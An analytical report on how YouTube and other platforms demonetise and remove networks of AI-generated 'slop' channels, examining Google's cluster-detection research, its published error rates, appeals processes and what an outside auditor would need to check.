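Tom May complains in Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* that YouTube acts only after it has recommended such channels to millions of people. The 4.72 billion views support that complaint. The complaint applies less well to payment, because YouTube must approve a new channel's application to the Partner Program. A careful review at that stage could stop a bulk publisher before it earned anything, although the operator could wait until after the review to start publishing in bulk.

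### Payment for AI music and war footage

Music services have gone further than video platforms. On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced that tracks made entirely with AI would no longer receive a share of revenue from its music and premium subscriptions, though they can still earn advertising money. The table, based mainly on Flynn (2026), *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, shows how six services treat such tracks.

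| Service | Treatment of fully AI-made music |
|---|---|
| YouTube | No share of subscription income, but adverts can still pay |
| Tidal | Excluded from royalties at first, with a complete ban from 9 December 2026 |
| Bandcamp | Banned since January 2026 |
| Spotify | Labels AI artists and restricts recommendations; any track needs 1,000 streams to earn royalties |
| Deezer | Labels it and leaves it out of recommendations; doesn't pay for fraudulent streams |
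| Apple Music | A "Made With AI" label |

Spotify says large payouts attract spam, and its own payouts rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024. Its threshold works without an AI detector. Inception Point AI's podcast episodes averaged 69 downloads each, so under a similar rule the average episode would have earned nothing. To earn money, the operator would have had to make fewer, more popular episodes or buy fake listeners. But a human musician with 900 streams also earns nothing under Spotify's threshold.

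Under its approach, YouTube must decide which tracks are *fully* AI. It uses its own detection technology, uploaders' disclosures and watermarks, according to *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026). Musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription income. An operator could therefore have somebody sing one line on each track and argue that the tracks were only AI-assisted.

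The music rule also discourages disclosure. An AI label alone doesn't stop a video from earning money, but an uploader who admits that a track is entirely AI-made now loses subscription income. If the generator adds no watermark, an uploader who doesn't admit it only has to get past YouTube's detector.

X suspends revenue sharing for creators who post AI-made war footage without a label. This gives operators the opposite incentive from the music rule, because adding the label protects their income. It could work well against someone who invents attacks to earn advertising money, provided X can recognise the footage. YouTube's broader penalty for missing labels is slower. *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* reserves it for creators who "consistently" fail to disclose, so an operator could post several fabricated battles before it applied.

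### What platforms gain and lose

May thinks YouTube is lenient because of how it makes money. On a subscription service, every AI-made track that people play takes a share of the royalty pool from other artists, whereas on a service funded by advertising, another video is another place to put an advert. YouTube's decision on music fits this theory, since the company removed AI tracks from the subscription pool but let them keep earning advertising income.

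The theory doesn't explain Shorts well. YouTube pays Shorts creators from a common pool too, so a popular AI-made Short leaves less for everyone else. The difference is more likely to be bargaining power. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make the change. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record labels, said AI tracks were "pulling market share and money away from human artists", but that the financial effect so far wasn't significant. The millions of people who make Shorts work separately and can't put the same pressure on YouTube.

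Direct advertising income from the biggest slop channels also seems too small to explain much. In YouTube's example, the company keeps about 63 cents per thousand views. At that rate, the 16 channels would have earned YouTube about $3 million over their lifetimes, and all 278 channels in Kapwing's survey, with 63 billion views, about $40 million. By comparison, YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. Much of the $40 million isn't extra income, because many viewers would otherwise have watched something else on YouTube.

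YouTube has a stronger reason to avoid a general rule against AI. It encourages creators to use the AI video and music generators made by its parent company, Google, so it could hardly refuse to pay everyone who uses them. Diab told Flynn that using Lyria, Google's music model, to assist with a song shouldn't stop anyone from earning revenue.

Poor content also costs YouTube money. Advertisers may leave if their adverts appear beside fake disasters, and YouTube warns that all creators earn less when advertisers lose trust. Halprin said viewers find manipulative videos off-putting and may not return to the channel, "or maybe even the platform". In January, chief executive Neal Mohan made fighting AI slop a priority for 2026 while promising to support good AI content, as Bloomberg Government's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reported. YouTube has also tested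 viewer surveys to identify slop. These could reveal dissatisfaction that watch time doesn't measure, since people sometimes regret watching videos they finished.

YouTube's commercial interests therefore favour paying for AI videos that people like and excluding those that drive people away. A regulator with nothing to gain might choose a similar rule, so the conflict of interest doesn't make the rule wrong. The conflict is more worrying in enforcement, because outsiders can't tell whether YouTube is more lenient with channels that attract large audiences or use Google's tools. YouTube could reduce this concern by publishing how many channels it demonetises in each category, how many views they had and how often it reverses a decision.

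YouTube could profit from demonetising a channel if it kept showing adverts on the channel's videos, because it could keep the operator's 55% of the advertising revenue as well as its own 45%. Its policy allows it to refund advertisers in some cases, and doing so routinely would remove this incentive.

### Channels that don't need the platform's money

Demonetisation leaves a channel's videos online and has no effect on an operator who never wanted advertising income. At 20 cents a video, a political group could make 5,000 videos for $1,000, a small sum for a campaign. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO finds 420 YouTube channels allegedly spreading political misinformation across Europe* (2025) quotes YouTube as saying that it had removed all the channels the Guardian flagged, because they broke its spam rules.

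Commercial operators can find other income too. Davis sells an online course, and a popular channel can advertise a sponsor in its videos without giving the platform a share. The $45 that Gemini's radio agent charged for a month of sponsorship would pay for 225 videos at 20 cents each. A platform could ban undeclared sponsorship, but it would have trouble detecting payments made outside the platform.

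The operator of Beatline Sports failed to get podcast advertising, which had much the same effect as demonetisation. But the network cost only about $100 a day to run, so he could keep publishing on donations. A company with eight employees would have had to stop much sooner. Demonetisation is therefore weakest against the cheapest networks, which also have the least human checking.

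## Finding and removing networks of automated channels

A platform that can't stop a network by withholding money can still remove its channels. Deleting single videos has little effect because an agent can easily replace them. Platforms therefore also use *cluster enforcement*, in which they act against a group of accounts that they judge to share an operator or production system.

### One story in 400 versions

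Suppose an operator has 400 channels and an agent that invents a story about a supermarket chain closing its shops. The agent makes a version for each of 400 towns, with different voices, pictures and wording. YouTube compares hashes to automatically block copies of videos it has already removed, but these 400 files are all different, so removing one doesn't help to find the rest.

A person reviewing one video at a time would do little better. Each video looks like a dull item of local news, and the reviewer would have to contact the supermarket to learn that it was false. YouTube normally gives a channel a warning for its first violation and terminates it after three strikes within 90 days. Under this process, removing the network would take 1,600 separate findings. However, YouTube can terminate a channel at once for severe abuse or if the channel is devoted to breaking a rule.

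A reviewer who saw ten of the videos side by side would notice that only the town had changed. Outside investigators linked the war-news channels and the paid actors' channels in much the same way. One decision can then cover all 400 channels, but a wrong decision can remove a lot of innocent work.

### How Google's system works

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system built at Google to find networks of automated channels. One part uses Google's internal data to group accounts that probably share an operator or an automated script. Another part checks the channels' words, sound and pictures for signs that AI produced them from a template. The system treats a group as suspect when its accounts appear closely related and a large enough share of them publish similar synthetic content.

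The paper doesn't give that share. Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* interprets the paper to mean that the entire cluster is removed once enough accounts use the same template. If so, a channel could be removed because of what related channels published.

In the content check, one model writes a short summary of a channel's videos and publishing behaviour, and a language model then judges the channel from that summary. This takes much less compute than having a large model watch every video, but an error in the summary carries through to the verdict.

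Google also needs to update the classifier when new kinds of spam appear. *Low-rank adaptation* updates the model by training a small set of additional parameters and leaving the rest unchanged, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model. *Automatic prompt optimisation* uses software to improve the model's instructions. Both methods need correctly labelled examples, which Mathur and colleagues say were scarce for the newest video generators.

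The system acts without human review on channels that score above a high threshold. It removes channels that look authentic from the queue and sends ambiguous ones to human reviewers. It collects evidence for a fixed period before it classifies anything, so viewers may see some of the videos in the meantime.

The paper reports the content classifier's performance in several categories. For stories read by a synthetic voice, 95% of the cases the classifier marked for automatic enforcement were real violations (its *precision*), and it caught 83% of all violations (its *recall*). For every 1,000 violations, it would catch 830 and wrongly mark about 44 innocent cases. For sexual content, precision was also 95%, but recall was 68%.

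Automatic approval was less reliable for shock and gore, a category the paper links to child safety. Its precision there was 72%, so 28 of every 100 cases the classifier cleared were violations. The paper lists no automatic enforcement results for this category.

### Two abstracts with different results

Google has published two abstracts under the paper's title. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system already in use, while Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe a framework and its test results.

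| | Liu, Orten and colleagues | Liu, Tan and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Deployed at "a major Online Video Platform" | Designed for online video platforms |
| Task | Identify and terminate clusters | Identify and sort clusters |
| Main result | 50,000 clusters with 130,000 channels terminated in six months | Tested on 16,250 candidate channels a week in six categories of abuse |
| False positives | Not given | Below 0.05% |
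| Automation | Human reviews cut by 50% | 74% of cases routed automatically |
| Review time saved | About 83 hours, over an unstated period | More than 1,100 hours a week |

The full text gives neither the number of terminations nor the false positive rate. It reports that the system cut the time to validate a cluster by 32%, and that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. The figure of 130,000 terminated channels appears only in one abstract, and the low false positive rate only in the other, so these two results may not describe the same version of the system, although the two abstracts and the full text may just be different drafts.

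Google hasn't named the platform. In *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, Fstoppers says YouTube appears to be using the system, but advises readers to treat the paper as research rather than a confirmed description of YouTube. YouTube terminated roughly 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook. If the platform is YouTube, 130,000 channels in six months would be about 2% of all terminations at the 2025 rate.

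The average cluster was surprisingly small, at 2.6 channels. If every cluster had at least two channels, at least 20,000 of the 50,000 clusters were pairs, and no more than 75 could have had 400 channels. The system may have found fragments of larger networks, or most operators may have run only a few channels. Mistakes are also more likely to affect ordinary people when clusters are small, because many creators have a main channel and a second one.

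The savings in the other abstract are plausible. Routing 74% of 16,250 channels automatically would spare people about 12,000 reviews a week and leave about 4,200. If the 1,100 hours saved all came from those 12,000 reviews, each had taken about five and a half minutes, which is enough time to skim several videos but not to check whether their stories are true.

### What a low error rate leaves out

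A *false positive rate* is the share of innocent channels that a system wrongly flags. With 16,250 candidates, a rate of 0.05% means at most about eight wrongly flagged channels a week, and fewer if many candidates are guilty. That would be an excellent rate for a system whose decisions can put someone out of business.

The rate depends heavily on which channels were candidates. Suppose 15,000 of them were obviously innocent and 1,250 were hard to judge. All eight mistakes could be among the hard cases, where the rate would then be 0.64%. The abstract calls the test set representative but doesn't explain how Google chose it.

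The rate also depends on who decided which channels were innocent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how much reviewing can affect a measured rate. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked, so the figure could have risen even if the posts had not changed.

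*The Synthetic Gap*, Google's companion paper by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI agents that investigate suspicious clusters and write up the evidence. It proposes measuring the agents' accuracy by how often they agree with a human analyst. This test is practical, but if the agents and the analyst both mistook a plain educational channel for slop, their agreement would count as accuracy.

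Neither abstract gives recall, the share of spam channels that the system catches. The false positive rate alone can't show this, because a system that flagged no channels would have a rate of zero. If 2,000 of the 16,250 candidates belonged to spam networks, automatic enforcement at the 68% to 83% recall in the full paper would miss between 340 and 640 of them, though human reviewers might catch some of those.

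A system can have high recall among candidate networks and still miss networks that never became candidates. *The Synthetic Gap* states that the signals used to detect coordination "often have recall gaps". A platform could therefore report high accuracy while large networks remained online.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Google terminated 130,000 channels in six months, or about 5,000 a week. If 95% precision applied to those terminations, about 250 channels a week would be wrongly terminated, not eight. The 95% and the eight could both be right if human review and the cluster requirement remove most of the classifier's mistakes, or if Google measured them on different data. Only Google can say which explanation is correct.

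### Coordinated accounts on X and Moltbook

Outside researchers see much less than a platform does, but other people can check their methods. Neylan and colleagues had to link YouTube channels through public details, such as similar names, profile pictures, creation dates and descriptions. These details can strongly suggest that the channels share an operator, but they can't show who it is.

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X. Most of the activity was commercial, and political claims made up 0.038% of posts. The automation was crude, and most reactions to the posts came from inside the network. X had suspended 96.79% of the accounts by the time the researchers checked.

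That suspension rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how long the accounts lasted or how many people saw them before they were suspended. The study is also limited evidence about channel agents, because better automation might leave different traces. It does suggest that a large network can have a small effect on real audiences, so the number of accounts removed is a poor measure of the harm a platform has prevented.

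Moltbook is a social network for AI agents where researchers can study agents acting together. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) collected 30 days of its activity, covering 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. Their main definition of a coordination episode is at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes. They found 5,479 such episodes on posts, lasting about four minutes on average.

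Posts with an episode received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without one, and about 3.4 times as much exposure in periodic snapshots of the site's feeds. The engagement result is partly circular, since an episode consists of engagement. An interesting post could also attract five agents in ten minutes without any plan. When the researchers excluded accounts linked to running the site, the differences fell to about 4.7 times as much engagement and twice as much exposure.

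Mukherjee and colleagues call their results associations and warn that their labels, based partly on Moltbook's own spam markings, are not ground truth. Their dataset is therefore useful for developing detection methods but not for establishing how accurate they are.

Some of the flooding on Moltbook was much more obvious. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that 0.8% of posts carried roughly 10 million spam-affected comments, about half the comments in its data. In the data for *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), four accounts wrote 32.4% of 405,707 comments. To test whether they were working together, the study compared the time gaps between their comments on the same post with the random gaps expected from independent accounts.

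Researchers can also look for the effects of manipulation first, and then for the accounts behind it. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) first identifies products with an unusual distribution of ratings, without looking at who left them. It then scores accounts by how often they appear where the ratings look distorted. In tests that added artificial manipulators to old Amazon reviews, this score ranked a manipulator above an equally active innocent account about 74% of the time.

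That is far better than counting reviews, which did no better than chance, but it is not nearly good enough to justify deleting an account. Guo and colleagues say a distorted result doesn't by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility. On a video platform, the same approach could help investigators decide which sudden rises in views to examine first.

### Innocent clusters and harmful single channels

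A platform that finds a coordinated network still has to establish that it deceives people, floods the service or breaks some other rule, because coordination can be harmless. Fans of a singer may all share a new video within minutes, and a public broadcaster may upload the same election guide to thirty regional channels.

Sharing a tool is even weaker evidence than coordination. Mathur and colleagues group accounts that are likely to use the same generation service or script. Everyone who runs darkzOGx's free program uses the same script, and unrelated customers of a video generator may choose the same template. A schoolteacher could therefore resemble a spammer who uses the same software. A platform that had verified who operates each channel could tell one company with 30 channels from 30 customers of one tool.

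Jim Louderback, who writes a newsletter about the creator business, warns that shared templates, schedules and infrastructure can also make an efficient media company look like a slop factory, Fstoppers reports. A legitimate cooking publisher with channels in twelve languages might have all three, and a system that looked mainly for repetition might flag it even if its recipes were excellent.

Google's system has some protection against this. It sets a high threshold for automatic enforcement and requires synthetic content as well as related accounts. It also includes a safeguard against accidental removals, but the paper doesn't describe that safeguard. Automated decisions expire periodically so that old data doesn't lead to new penalties. These are sensible precautions, but creators can't tell how well they work.

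YouTube's viewer survey asks people to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reports concerns about the survey's accuracy and about whether Google will use the answers to train its own video models. The ratings are poor evidence of how a video was made, because viewers could mistake a person's work for AI. Creators who never show their faces, such as a retired sailor who makes simple drawings of knots, are at particular risk of this.

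Cluster enforcement also can't find an agent that runs a single channel. Lost Harbours has only one channel, so it forms no cluster, even if it publishes a made-up story about a mutiny every day. Mathur and colleagues treat the cluster requirement as a safeguard for individuals experimenting with new tools, and the limit is reasonable for a system that deletes whole channels. The platform must therefore rely on labels, complaints and ordinary review for single channels.

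### Appeals after a termination

When YouTube terminates a channel, the ban covers all the owner's existing channels, any new ones, and any in which the owner repeatedly or prominently appears, according to its *Channel or account terminations*. This makes it harder for a banned operator to continue under another name, but if YouTube mistakenly links someone to a terminated channel, that person can lose several channels.

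The YouTuber Enderman appears to have been caught this way in November 2025. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* reports that YouTube terminated Enderman's second channel because of a supposed link to another channel with three copyright strikes. Enderman could see no connection and blamed an automated system. YouTube later reversed the ban. The case involved copyright rather than AI slop, but finding a network of slop channels also depends on YouTube linking accounts correctly.

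A creator gets one appeal and must submit it within a year. YouTube says people review appeals, but PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that several creators received rejections within minutes. After the complaints, YouTube rechecked hundreds of social media posts and the channels involved. It upheld the vast majority of terminations, reversed "only a handful" and found no fault in its systems. Creators who complain publicly aren't a random sample, so this check can't provide an overall error rate.

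An appeal is also easier to win if the creator knows what to dispute. A creator accused of posting a false video can offer evidence that it is true, but one accused of belonging to a cluster needs to know which other channels are in it and, at least in general terms, why YouTube linked them. YouTube could name the other channels without revealing its detection methods.

If an appeal fails, some creators can apply for a new channel a year after the termination. The scheme doesn't restore their old subscribers or, according to Search Engine Journal, their videos.

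In October 2026, YouTube began testing a less drastic penalty for some spam violations. Eligible channels get 30 days in which they can't upload or comment (Oberoi, 2026, *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*). The owner can edit or remove the offending videos and submit the channel for review, or delete every video and unlock the channel immediately. Either way, the channel can keep its subscribers, and a creator who deletes every video can also keep the right to earn money.

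The first option is clearly better for a creator who made an honest mistake. The second helps a bulk publisher far more than a human creator. A human creator might lose ten years' work, while an operator whose agent makes videos for 20 cents each could replace 1,000 of them for $200 and keep the audience. YouTube should at least require such a channel to pass a review before it earns money again.

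### How often YouTube gets it wrong

YouTube did not say how many of its 12 million channel terminations in 2025 were appealed or reversed, so nobody outside the company can estimate the error rate. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 12,000 wrongly terminated channels. Most of the terminations were for spam, scams and similar abuse, and many of the owners probably had no good grounds for appeal.

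The overturn rate of under 1% in Google's paper doesn't establish how many terminations were wrong. Fstoppers calculates that 1% of 50,000 clusters would be about 500, or roughly 1,300 channels at the average cluster size. That figure would include only people who appealed and won. If someone didn't understand the notice or lost an appeal unfairly, their termination would count as correct.

The paper also doesn't say whether the rate is a share of all decisions or only of appeals. If 3% of owners appealed and a third of them won, YouTube would have overturned 1% of all terminations but 33% of those it reviewed on appeal, a much more worrying figure.

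Across all platforms in the EU, companies reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. This total includes decisions about individual posts and reduced visibility, so the 30% rate can't be applied to channel terminations. The reversals still suggest that many of the appealed decisions were wrong.

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, said it had received no help from YouTube (AFP, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*). YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data (The Sun, Malaysia, *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*). Privacy is a fair concern, especially when a case involves several people's accounts, but an independent appeal is of little use if the reviewer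 can't see why YouTube linked those accounts.

### What an outside auditor would need

YouTube's public enforcement report can't fill these gaps. Its main measure of harmful viewing, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, excludes spam. According to YouTube's change log, the appeals total counts only appeals against video removals. Since a change in 2025, the channel count includes a channel with several violations only once, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable.

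In August 2025, the accounting firm EY completed the second annual set of audit reports that the DSA requires on Google's largest services, including YouTube. To judge enforcement against clusters of linked accounts, an auditor would need a random sample of terminated clusters, with the evidence that linked each account to its cluster. The auditor should mix these with clusters that the system cleared and give them to reviewers who don't know the original decisions.

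The sample would have to be large. If reviewers checked 300 of the 50,000 terminated clusters and found no mistakes, up to about 500 terminations could still be wrong. To confirm a false positive rate below 0.05%, the auditor would have to test about 6,000 innocent channels and find none wrongly flagged. The auditor should also report errors separately for channels without a presenter, for companies with several channels and for each language, since a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a single group.

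Recall is harder to measure. If one channel in 1,000 belonged to a network, a random sample of 5,000 would contain only about five. With less work, the auditor could take networks that journalists and researchers discovered independently, then check how many of those channels YouTube had already found and how many views they had received by then. These networks aren't a random sample, but YouTube didn't choose them, so the test would be harder to bias in its favour.

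Google already reports on networks of channels used in political campaigns. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists networks individually, with the number of channels, their languages and the positions they promoted. One entry for May covers 5,090 channels linked to China, and another covers 157 linked to the United States. The bulletin doesn't give the channels' views or the results of any appeals.

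YouTube could publish the same kind of list for large commercial networks and add their views, how long they stayed online and how many terminations it reversed. Totals would be enough for the thousands of pairs. Only auditors and appeal bodies should get the detailed evidence, because publishing it would expose innocent people's data and help operators rebuild their networks.
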